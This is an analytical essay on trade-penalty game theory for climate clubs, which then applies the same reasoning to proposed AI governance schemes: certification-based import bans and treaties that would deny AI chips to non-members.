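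Their other objection concerns the algorithm that finds the stable clubs. It starts with some set of members, picks a group of regions at random and switches each of them in or out. If every region in that group gains, the algorithm keeps the change. It continues until it can find no group that would gain by switching together. (For six of the 44 combinations it never settled, and went round and round among small clubs.)

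In the linked game, five players who contribute nothing would all gain by switching together, so an algorithm of this kind would eventually reject the bad outcome. The students had to decide separately, and some groups failed to coordinate. Nordhaus allows regions to move together, which removes the coordination problem that the experiments were designed to study.

The problem may not arise in every version of Nordhaus's club. With a 2 per cent tariff, he estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member and lose $10 billion as the only outsider. Joining costs it $8.2 billion at a carbon price of $25, which is less than either amount, so it should join whether it expects to be first or last. For the United States, at least, this looks like the game that everyone joins rather than a tipping game, although the $23 billion gain again depends on nobody retaliating.

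Casari and Tavoni had 315 students play 30 rounds in groups of three, each with a large, a medium and a small player. In the club version, players could sign a treaty that took effect if at least two signed. Those who signed then had to contribute and to penalize anyone who didn't. Free riders chose in advance whether to retaliate if penalized, and about 60 per cent of the time they chose to.

That is less than the automatic retaliation in Barrett and Dannenberg's payoff tables, but much more than Nordhaus's zero. With the invented values from the earlier example (a payoff of 4 for taxing a partner that doesn't respond, and −1 for being that partner), a 60 per cent chance of retaliation by each outsider would lower the tipping point in High from 2.5 to about 1.8, so two partners would be enough instead of three.

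Countries might retaliate more often than the students did. Students who retaliated lost points and gained nothing, whereas in Barrett and Dannenberg's model a country that answers a tariff with its own is better off than one that doesn't. The law might discourage some retaliation. In 2019, Barrett and Dannenberg described the WTO's position on tying trade restrictions to treaties as ambiguous, but thought its rulings favoured multilateral efforts over unilateral ones. A proposal on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026), would put both a uniform surcharge and much higher duties on outsiders' carbon-intensive goods. If WTO panels accepted such a club as lawful, outsiders would lose their legal excuse for retaliating but would still have an economic reason to do so.

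### What the penalty costs members

In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked game, a trade barrier costs a member exactly as much as it costs the outsider. Suppose instead that a member bears only a share *s* of the outsider's loss. Joining then pays when

(*b* − *c*)(*k* − *s*(*N* − 1 − *k*)) > α − β

With *s* = 1 this is the condition from the second experiment. Smaller shares lower the tipping point:

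| Share of the outsider's loss that a member also bears | None | Half | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tipping point in High | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Tipping point in Low | 3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

In Low the difference has little practical effect, because all four other players must join in every case.

*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle case in a model of 12 unequal regions. In its main comparison, non-members lose up to 0.6 per cent of what they earn from production that causes emissions. When members had to bear half of the losses they imposed, the penalties did less to hold the coalition together, and emissions were higher than with free penalties. This agrees with the formula. However, when several coalitions were stable, the model selected the one with the highest total payoff, so, like Nordhaus's model, it can't show whether countries would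 get stuck in a worse coalition.

The same model also compares penalties with rewards for members, such as shared technology and lower tariffs. At equal rates, penalties and rewards supported coalitions of similar size. Penalties cut emissions more, but rewards left the regions much better off in total, and keeping every region in the coalition took a higher rate of penalty than of reward. Barrett and Dannenberg dismissed lower tariffs as a reward because tariffs were already low. That objection doesn't apply to shared technology, so their argument for penalties is weaker where members can offer something other than lower tariffs.

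If a penalty is expensive, some members may also fail to impose it. Casari and Tavoni charged players 1 point for each free rider they penalized. In the club version, players who contributed without signing the treaty could choose whether to penalize, and they did so 44 per cent of the time. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had no choice about whether to penalize. If each trade barrier in the linked game had only a 50 per cent chance of being imposed, the tipping point in High would rise from 2.5 to 3, and the linked game in Low would become a dilemma again.

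Penalties also explain why Casari and Tavoni's club lowered earnings even though it raised contributions. Not counting penalties, its players earned an average of 15.4 points a round, more than players without a club, but they lost more than that gain by punishing one another.

### Which countries join first

When countries are unequal, whether another country should join depends on which countries are members as well as how many. Suppose a small country in the High version has free trade worth 12 tokens in total, as in the experiment, but 6 of them come from one large partner and 2 from each of three small ones. Under full retaliation, it gains by joining if its trade with members is worth more than 7.5 tokens. It would therefore gain if the large partner and one small one were members, since that trade is worth 8 tokens, but not if only the three small partners were, since that trade is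 worth 6.

A treaty could therefore tip with fewer members than the experiments suggest if it begins with countries that have large shares of trade, and it might never tip if it begins without them. An entry-into-force threshold could allow for this by counting shares of trade instead of countries. The Montreal Protocol's threshold similarly used shares of consumption.

In Nordhaus's model, regions are more likely to join if they trade a lot, suffer heavily from climate change, emit little carbon relative to their output and can cut emissions cheaply. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined 88 per cent of the time, the European Union 83, the United States 70, China 63, India 53 and South Africa 45.

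Regions also disagreed about which carbon price the club should set. If a tonne of CO2 does $25 of damage worldwide and the tariff is 5 per cent, South Africa would prefer a carbon price of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. The students did not face this problem, because the experimenters had set the same contribution size for everybody.

A penalty can also make inequality worse. Casari and Tavoni set the fine at 2 points for the large player, 5 for the medium one and 8 for the small one, reasoning that trade sanctions hit small economies harder. The small player averaged 12.8 points with the club and 15.3 without it. The large player's average barely changed, at 14.7 points with the club and 14.3 without it. A small country might reasonably vote against such a club even if it would feel obliged to join once the club existed.

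Payments between members might help to win such countries over, but Nordhaus excludes them from his model because any division of the gains invites a rival offer. If three regions share 300 units equally, for example, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Cai and colleagues avoid this bargaining by fixing a rule that pays each region according to what it adds to the coalition. In their model, this rule supported larger coalitions in the long run than having no payments, provided members accept the rule and don't renegotiate it.

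Europe's border charge on carbon offers some evidence from real, unequal trading partners. It applies a carbon price to imports of goods such as steel, cement and fertilisers. Nordhaus had expected such charges to do little for participation, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research describes more optimistic results from a newer model with 43 countries in *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally*. In the model, each country either pays the charge to the EU or joins a coalition by pricing carbon at home, and its choice depends partly on who has already joined. Down To Earth reports in *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders* that global emissions in the model fall by 73 per cent more than they would under the EU's climate policy alone.

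Early experience supports the same conclusion, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), although poorer partners need support. But the EU introduced its carbon charge on imports mainly to stop production from moving abroad. The charge is much narrower than the trade war in the experiment, and a foreign government has an extra reason to price carbon itself if the money would otherwise go to the EU.

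### When other trade is not secure

The guarantee of free trade for groups that didn't link doesn't change the tipping point, but it affects the choice to link. If countries expected trade to break down anyway, they would risk less by linking.

The tipping point depends on whether outsiders can trade freely with one another, as they did in the linked game. If they couldn't, staying out would be less attractive. In the extreme case where outsiders have no free trade with anybody, the tipping point would fall from 2.5 to 1 in High and from 3.5 to 3 in Low.

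Distrust among members has the opposite effect. If a new member could expect only half the usual gains from trade with the others, the tipping point in High would rise to 3.3, so all four others would have to join first. Low would no longer be a tipping game. Members that impose tariffs on one another over unrelated disputes would therefore weaken the treaty, because access to their markets is what they offer new members.

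### When free riding becomes more tempting

A free rider in the experiments always gained 3 tokens, and the students could work out the tipping point from a table. Governments would have to estimate the tipping point, which could change after they signed a treaty.

In High, doubling the gain from free riding to 6 tokens would raise the tipping point only from 2.5 to 3, and the tipping game would not disappear until the gain reached 12. In Low, it would disappear at 4. Cheaper clean technology would lower the tipping point, because a country would save less by not contributing.

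Deeper emission cuts are one reason the gain from staying outside a treaty could grow. Nordhaus gives the example of a large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage. If a tonne of CO2 does $25 of damage worldwide, the country would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own and would have to raise it to $25 to join the club. If the damage is $100, it would have to raise the price from $10 to $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price, while the tariff the country would pay as an outsider stays the same. A trade penalty strong enough to get countries to join a modest treaty may therefore be too weak when the treaty requires deeper cuts.

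Cai and colleagues find that membership can also become less attractive while the rules stay the same. As the world warms in their model, members limit their emissions increasingly more than non-members do. The stable coalition therefore shrinks, and the penalty needed to keep every region in the coalition rises.

Their model also includes climate tipping, an abrupt event that permanently increases the damage from warming and is unrelated to the tipping point for joining a treaty. Climate tipping tends to reduce participation. India leaves when such an event first becomes possible, at 2°C of warming around 2046, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after it happens in 2060. The United States, the European Union, Japan and other rich countries stay throughout. But under a different assumption about how fast damage grows, the European Union and some other rich countries also leave for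 a time, so the details deserve little weight.

Another complication is leakage, in which production moves to countries that don't limit their emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg left it out because their model doesn't describe what countries produce. They expect leakage would make a small group of countries less willing to act without a trade link and more eager to create one.

### From five players to almost 200 countries

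The formula gives some idea of how the tipping point changes with the number of countries. In the experiment, joining was more profitable than staying out once over 62.5 per cent of the other players had joined in High, or 87.5 per cent in Low. With 100 other countries instead of four, these percentages stay the same if a country's total gain from free trade is unchanged and spread over more partners. They fall to just over 50 per cent if each additional partner is worth as much as each of the original four. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because a country's trade doesn't grow 25-fold when it has 25 times as many partners.

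Even with the same percentage threshold, a larger group can behave differently, because in a large group a small difference in how likely each player is to join can decide the outcome. If each of four other players is 70 per cent likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance that enough of them join in High is about 65 per cent. With 100 others, it is about 95 per cent. If each is only 55 per cent likely to join, the chance is 39 per cent with four others and 7 per cent with 100.

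Many governments would wait to see what the largest economies did before deciding, which could make an agreement succeed or fail sooner. Casari and Tavoni's groups were even smaller than Barrett and Dannenberg's, so we can't tell from their experiment which is more likely.

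## A proposed import ban on goods made with uncertified AI

AI resembles climate change in that one country's weak rules can harm people elsewhere. Criminals abroad can use a poorly controlled model for fraud, and thieves can copy it. Strict rules burden the country that adopts them but benefit everyone. To address this, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that countries meeting an international standard ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that don't meet it.

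### How certification would work

A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would work with national regulators to set minimum standards, then check whether each country meets them. To pass, a country would need adequate laws and the capacity to enforce them. In one version of the standard, governments would license large data centres, the companies that train large models, and the models themselves. The model licences might cover, for example, any model that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt.

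The IAIO would certify countries, not companies. National regulators would inspect their own firms, so leading AI countries wouldn't have to show trade secrets to international inspectors. A country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms.

Certified countries would bar imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries advanced chips and other AI inputs, which is the main penalty in some proposed AI treaties.

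*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes two versions of the proposal, "basic" and "strong" enforcement. In the basic version, each participating country decides whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

Governments usually have to find the political will to punish an offender, and each would prefer to leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues argue that the strong version reverses this problem, because the penalty applies by default and governments would have to act together to avoid it. They concede that this version would be harder to start. If a major market left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to the basic version or collapse.

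The 2023 report presents compulsory restrictions as an option. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, includes the import ban in the certification standards and lists a chip export ban as a possible addition.

### Precedents in aviation, shipping and banking

The proposal borrows from three international bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works against money laundering. All three assess countries and leave the penalties to governments or markets.

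| Body | What it assesses | What a country can lose by failing | What others must identify to apply the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAO | Oversight of airlines and airports | Its airlines' access to foreign markets | The airline |
| IMO | Compliance with shipping standards | Its ships' access to foreign ports | The ship |
| FATF | Laws against money laundering, and whether they work | Its good name with foreign banks, if it goes on a "grey" or "black" list | The country a payment comes from |
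| IAIO (proposed) | Oversight of AI | Export markets, and possibly its supply of chips | AI used anywhere in a product's supply chain |

In aviation, the United States can ban all of a country's airlines if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China recognizes foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet those standards. In shipping, the penalty can also affect third parties, since a ship from a compliant country risks costly inspections and delays if it uses a non-compliant country's ports.

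Trager and colleagues cite the record of these bodies as a reason for optimism. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. These figures don't show how much the threat of exclusion contributed. Aircraft also became much safer over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues note that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

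A country that turns away an unsafe airline also protects its own passengers, so it has a reason to enforce the rule whatever other countries do. It has the same kind of reason to enforce an import ban on a dangerous AI product. That reason is weaker for an ordinary product designed with uncertified AI, because the product itself may be safe.

### What regulators would have to detect

Suppose a manufacturer in a certified country makes hospital pumps and pays a firm in an uncertified country to maintain their control software. An engineer at that firm uses an AI model to rewrite part of the software. The manufacturer installs the new version and exports the pumps to another certified country.

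A customs officer sees a pump and a document naming the country where it was assembled. To apply the ban, the officer would need to know that a foreign contractor had worked on the pump's software, that the contractor had used AI, and which model it was. The officer cannot learn any of this from the pump, since code written with AI can look just like code written without it.

The answer also depends on how countries word the ban, which Trager and colleagues describe in more than one way. One version requires a product's whole supply chain to lie in certified countries, while another requires only that any AI used to develop the product was trained in a certified country. If the engineer used a model trained in a certified country, the pump would be illegal under the first version and legal under the second.

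The second rule is less burdensome, but exporters in an uncertified country could avoid the penalty by switching to certified models, even if their government regulated nothing. Only that country's own AI developers would lose business, and many countries have few of those. Members could prevent this by refusing to supply their models to uncertified countries, which the proposal allows, but they would then have to control who uses their software abroad.

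It is difficult to cut off foreign users from an AI model quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The think tank CEPA called the order unworkable in *US AI export controls cause furor*, partly because software "easily crosses physical borders". A supplier can check a customer's location more easily than their nationality, so a ban on whole countries might work better. But someone in a certified country could still pass on access, or a copy of the model, to someone in a banned country.

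Trager and colleagues write that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators unless regulators can rely on one another's standards. One method they discuss is chain-of-custody auditing, which the Forest Stewardship Council uses for wood. Auditors follow the wood from forest to shop, and only certified companies may handle it. For the pump, each supplier would have to record which models it had used and pass the record on. An auditor could check these records in a certified country, but would have much more trouble in an uncertified one, whose government has no duty to help.

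The strong version, which would require every certified country to enforce the ban, would make tracing easier because the country importing the pumps could trust the manufacturer's government to have checked the software. In the basic version, the manufacturer's country might have no ban, so the importing country would have to investigate for itself. Even in the strong version, the manufacturer's government would need to notice a software update that arrived over the internet without passing through customs.

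Most goods made with AI do not contain it. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on imports from non-members, covering goods made with ozone-destroying chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible.

### How missed goods weaken the penalty

The payoffs from the second experiment are not estimates for AI, but they can illustrate how much detection matters. Suppose the ban stops only some of the trade between members and outsiders, because it doesn't cover all goods and regulators miss some that it does cover, and that outsiders retaliate against an equal share. The table shows how many of the other four players must have joined before a player gains by joining.

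| Share of trade stopped | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High version | 3 | 3 | 4 | Joining never pays |
| Low version | 4 | Joining never pays | Joining never pays | Joining never pays |

In High, free trade with all four partners is worth 12 tokens and free riding is worth 3, so the ban must stop more than a quarter of an outsider's trade to create a tipping game. In Low, free trade is worth 4 tokens, so the ban must stop more than three quarters. If 60 per cent of an outsider's exports involved uncertified AI and regulators caught 40 per cent of those, the ban would stop 24 per cent of its trade, which is too little to create a tipping game even in High.

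Members could make up for poor detection with harsher punishment, for instance by barring all of a company's products after one violation. That would encourage exporters to keep honest records. It would also make mistakes more damaging, and Barrett's warning that severe punishments are less credible applies here too.

So many companies now use AI for coding, design or customer service that a strict ban could cover most of what an uncertified country sells. The nominal penalty would be large, but members would lose many of their suppliers and outsiders would have a strong reason to retaliate. A ban limited to AI services and a few sensitive products would be cheaper and easier to enforce, but it would threaten less trade.

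### Whether trade law would allow the ban

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that the restrictions are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. WTO agreements on goods and services let countries restrict trade to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. The agreements also have exceptions for national security. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could provide.

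One objection is that the ban depends on how a product was made rather than what it is. The proposal responds that the exceptions can "arguably" cover production methods as well as final products, so the point is open to dispute.

The ban might also have to pass the WTO's necessity test. A panel would consider how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. The appendix argues that the dangers of AI easily make the goal important enough, and that the ban would probably pass overall if it reduced those dangers. But if most uncertified AI went undetected, the ban would contribute little to safety and be harder to defend legally.

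The most awkward question is whether a less restrictive measure exists. A careful company in an uncertified country would lose its export markets because of its government's failings, even though members could have certified the company itself. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. It objected partly because the ban shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used turtle-safe nets. The United States made the rule more flexible, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised version in 2001. An AI ban might likewise need an exemption for companies that can prove they meet the standard. The exemption would make the ban fairer but reduce the pressure on governments to regulate.

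The legal argument also depends on the standards having broad international support. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could start with a few major countries, but a standard written by a small group would be easier to attack as protectionism.

### What the experiments suggest about the two versions

No experiment has tested a certification scheme, so applying Barrett and Dannenberg's results to one is an inference. Their basic condition should still apply: a country gains by joining only if the trade it would otherwise lose is worth more than what it gains from lax rules.

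Those gains probably vary widely. A country with no large AI developers gains little from lax rules, and its cost of joining would be low if the IAIO did the monitoring. A leading AI country might gain much more, and a large home market would protect it from foreign bans. The penalty may therefore work best on countries whose rules have the least effect on the most advanced models.

The strong version resembles the Multilateral treatment, in which players who voted for the link had to contribute. A certified country that relaxed its AI rules or dropped its import ban would lose its certification, and with it access to the other members' markets. This would give each member some assurance that the others will keep their rules and bans in place. The basic version is closer to the Unilateral and Majority treatments, because a country that supports the scheme doesn't have to carry it out.

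The match is imperfect. The students committed only to contributing, while countries in the strong version would also commit to restricting trade. But supporters in the Multilateral treatment couldn't back out for five rounds, while a government could repeal its import ban at any time if it accepted losing certification.

Commitment mattered most in Low, where the trade at stake was barely enough to make joining worthwhile. If the same holds for AI, compulsory restrictions would matter most when the ban threatens little trade, which is more likely when detection is poor. But if the ban stops so little trade that joining is never worthwhile, making it compulsory won't persuade outsiders to join.

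The proposal also lacks an entry-into-force threshold. In the Multilateral treatment, such a threshold protected players from linking with too few partners. Harack sees an advantage in needing no treaty, and the scheme could certainly start sooner without one. But the first members would give up trade with everyone else before knowing whether others would follow. They could reduce this risk by agreeing that the restrictions start only once certified countries account for a large share of world trade in AI products.

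Retaliation by outsiders would again make joining less attractive. Trager and colleagues describe the threat of losing markets as an incentive for all states to join, but they don't work out what happens if outsiders close their own markets in return.

### What has become of the idea

Nobody has set up the IAIO. All 193 members of the United Nations took part in its first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, and a second session will follow in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The dialogue is for discussion and doesn't certify anyone.

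The proposal assumed that leading AI countries would soon have licensing, or something close to it, for an international body to assess. At the federal level, the United States has so far relied largely on voluntary promises. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page agreement at the White House that calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation, but the IAIO was not meant to certify self-regulation.

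Some American states have gone further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in California, New York and elsewhere share their main priorities with rules abroad, though they don't fully agree. But these states can't decide what the United States imports.

Agreement on minimum standards may also be difficult among countries with smaller AI industries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions. Most covered manipulation, harm to children and violations of rights, which older laws already banned. Prohibitions based on an AI system's capabilities are closer to the IAIO's concern with powerful models, but only a handful of the 20 jurisdictions had many of these.

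Parts of the idea appear in milder forms elsewhere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that countries recognize one another's AI safety rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have compliance reviews or market-access arrangements for foreign AI services. Mutual recognition rewards countries with compatible rules by making trade easier. It requires much less tracing than a ban because companies that want the benefit have a reason to supply the evidence themselves.

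Governments are also forming clubs around AI supply chains, but for other reasons. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Such a club encourages outsiders to improve their AI rules only if better rules would get them in, and nothing in that description suggests they would.

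## Two proposed treaties that would deny AI chips to outsiders

Two treaties proposed in late 2025 would deny advanced AI chips to countries that don't join. Both are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely.

One proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

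The other proposal, the middle-power agreement, would start without the United States or China. Middle powers are countries such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European states, which have advanced industries but can't match those two in AI. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and of its population. It is designed to accompany inspection rules such as MIRI's, so the two proposals differ mainly in which countries start and how they bring in the rest.

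### What outsiders would lose and members would keep

| | MIRI agreement | Middle-power agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Members normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment for making them | Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders |
| AI services | Outsiders may still rent monitored chips in member countries | Members restrict imports of AI services from outsiders |
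| If an outsider pursues dangerous AI | Sanctions, with sabotage or military force as a last resort | Penalties that rise to full economic isolation, with force in extreme cases |
| Main benefit of joining | Members keep their chips, under supervision, and can buy more | Members avoid the penalties and share the cost of retaliation |

A country that joins MIRI's agreement must ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It must also restrict research into better training methods and put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The United States and China would give up far more under these rules than a country with no large AI developers would.

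The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Members can normally buy chips from one another, but they need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the equipment. If a country left the treaty, the chips it had bought would be obsolete within a few years, but any factories it had built could make new chips for much longer.

Outsiders could still rent chips over the internet, so a country that only wants to run existing AI services would lose less by staying out than one might expect from the ban on sales. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off this access as a possible further step. In a later post about outsiders, MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. Such services would be easier to identify than the uncertified AI behind an imported pump.

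The treaty proposed in the same post would let members use the coalition's computing clusters and offer poorer members technical help. Only members of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay for its regular budget. But those two would also run the treaty, each with a veto. A related draft from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of 15, with ten elected seats, that decides mostly by majority, and it has all members share the budget.

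A country could end up worse off by joining MIRI's agreement and then leaving than by never joining. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A country that never joined could keep the chips it had, though it would risk sanctions or worse if it pursued superintelligence. In the second experiment, players cooperated more reliably when they knew that supporters couldn't back out. MIRI's exit rule should likewise make members' promises more believable, but it also gives an undecided government a reason to delay joining.

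The two proposals also divide enforcement differently. MIRI's draft requires all members to withhold chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members don't have to take further action against outsiders themselves, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others. Members of the middle-power agreement would set limits on AI research in advance and impose the penalties together when an outsider crossed one.

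### Whether 20 per cent is enough

In the second experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated the tipping point as a number of other countries. Dividing their formula by the total number of other countries turns it into a share:

tipping share = 1/2 + *g*/(2*T*)

Here *g* is what a country gains by free riding, and *T* is the value of its free trade with all the others. When *g* is 3, the formula gives the same shares as before, which are 62.5 per cent in High (*T* = 12) and 87.5 per cent in Low (*T* = 4).

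| Gain from free riding, as a share of the trade at stake | 0% | 25% (High) | 50% | 75% (Low) | 100% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of other countries that must have joined | Over 50% | Over 62.5% | Over 75% | Over 87.5% | Joining never pays |

The share stays above half as long as free riding brings any gain, so by this calculation a treaty that takes effect at 20 per cent starts well below the level it needs to succeed. A country that joined at that point would gain free trade with a fifth of its partners and lose it with the other four fifths. In the five-player experiment, 20 per cent would be one player contributing alone, which was the worst position in the linked game.

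This is only an illustration, since it treats all countries as equal, assumes that every outsider retaliates in full, and uses GDP as a stand-in for trade. But it shows a difference from the Multilateral treatment, where supporters were never committed until the remaining players had a reason to follow. A 20 per cent threshold would protect a country from acting alone, but not from acting with too few partners.

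The drafters chose 20 per cent because they thought the coalition could reach it without the superpowers and still put real pressure on them. They expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. This is how a tipping game works, but the coalition has to survive while it grows from 20 per cent to the tipping point.

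Even 20 per cent may be hard to reach, because of the population requirement. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia together have well over a fifth of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its people. To meet that requirement, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. Most of those control little of the chip supply and would need other reasons to join.

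Some governments might join without a trade incentive. A middle power that has no chance of building superintelligence first gives up little by renouncing it, and if its leaders fear extinction, they may value the treaty for its own sake. In the formula, *g* is then negative. Joining would be worthwhile at 20 per cent only if that value exceeded 60 per cent of the trade at stake. This might be realistic if only AI products were at stake, but much less so for a broad embargo.

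If the restrictions cost members nothing, the tipping share in High falls to 25 per cent, which is still above the middle-power threshold. MIRI's coalition would then start above the tipping point, because the United States and China together produce a little over 40 per cent of world GDP. The assumption of no cost is also more plausible for MIRI's coalition, which would contain most of the world's leading AI companies and could shut out foreign AI services without losing much.

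Middle powers would give up the American and Chinese services that their own firms use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a count of 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. If the restrictions cost members twice as much as outsiders, the tipping share in High rises to 75 per cent.

### How much leverage chip-making gives

But GDP may be the wrong measure. The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies, and a small country that controls one step could do more harm to a superpower's AI programme than a large country that controls none. The table shows the supply chain in 2025, as Scher and colleagues and MIRI's later post describe it.

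| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, which designs the vast majority | United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the market | Taiwan |
| Making the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea (the first two) and the United States |

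In September 2026, Brookings still described the American technology industry as dependent on machines, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore threaten much more economic harm than its share of GDP suggests.

We can use the laboratory payoffs to estimate roughly how much more it would need. In the High version at 20 per cent membership, a new member loses a net 7.2 tokens of trade and gives up the 3 tokens it would gain by free riding. If members also supply scarce inputs that only members can buy, joining pays only if those inputs are worth more than 10.2 tokens to the new member, or 85 per cent of the value of all its ordinary trade. If the dispute affected only AI products worth 2 tokens in total, the threshold would fall to 4.2 tokens. A narrow agreement based on scarce inputs therefore has a better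 chance than a broad one, provided outsiders don't extend the dispute to other goods.

This also suggests a different threshold, in which the agreement would take effect only once its members controlled, say, all supply of one essential input. The Montreal Protocol's threshold similarly combined a minimum number of ratifications with a share of world consumption.

Several things weaken this leverage, however. Taiwan's share of its step in chip production is second only to ASML's monopoly on its machines, but most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state, and it relies on the United States for weapons and protection against China, so it could hardly join a treaty meant to pressure Washington. ASML is also exposed to American pressure, since American export rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology.

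A superpower also has existing factories and stocks of chips. The stocks would lose value within a few years as the chips wore out or became obsolete. But the middle-power drafters themselves expect superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a few years, so a cut-off might do its greatest damage only briefly. MIRI expects China to take longer because the machinery is so complex.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that hardware is still the decisive bottleneck. It says smuggling undermines enforcement of the American controls on China, and argues that a policy centred on chips no longer suits the technology. A middle-power coalition would face the same smuggling problem, and it would have to stop American purchases as well as Chinese ones.

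Better training methods also let developers do more with each chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about a month. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, but the restriction wouldn't bind outsiders. MIRI replies that a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That is reasonable for a small country, but not for the United States or China, which the middle-power agreement would confront first.

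MIRI's coalition would have far more control over the supply, since nearly every step in the table belongs to the United States or to countries close to it. Denying chips to the remaining countries should work much better if both superpowers join. But the threat of being denied chips can't explain why the superpowers themselves would join. MIRI relies on their leaders becoming frightened enough of superintelligence to do so, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was that frightened in mid-2025.

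### When winning the race is worth more than trade

A large enough prize for building superintelligence first would remove the tipping point. Suppose there are five countries and free trade is worth 3 units per partner, as in High, but a country that keeps racing now earns 17 units, and each country that stops gives everyone 4 units of safety. Trade barriers still cut the value of trade between members and outsiders to zero.

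| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It joins | 4 | 11 | 18 | 25 | 32 |
| It stays out | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 |

Each of the five countries gets 32 if all join and 29 if none does, so all would be better off with the treaty. But a lone outsider gets 33, even after losing all its trade. The gain from free riding is 13 and the trade at stake is only 12, so the tipping share is 104 per cent. No entry-into-force threshold can help, because joining isn't worthwhile even when every other country has joined.

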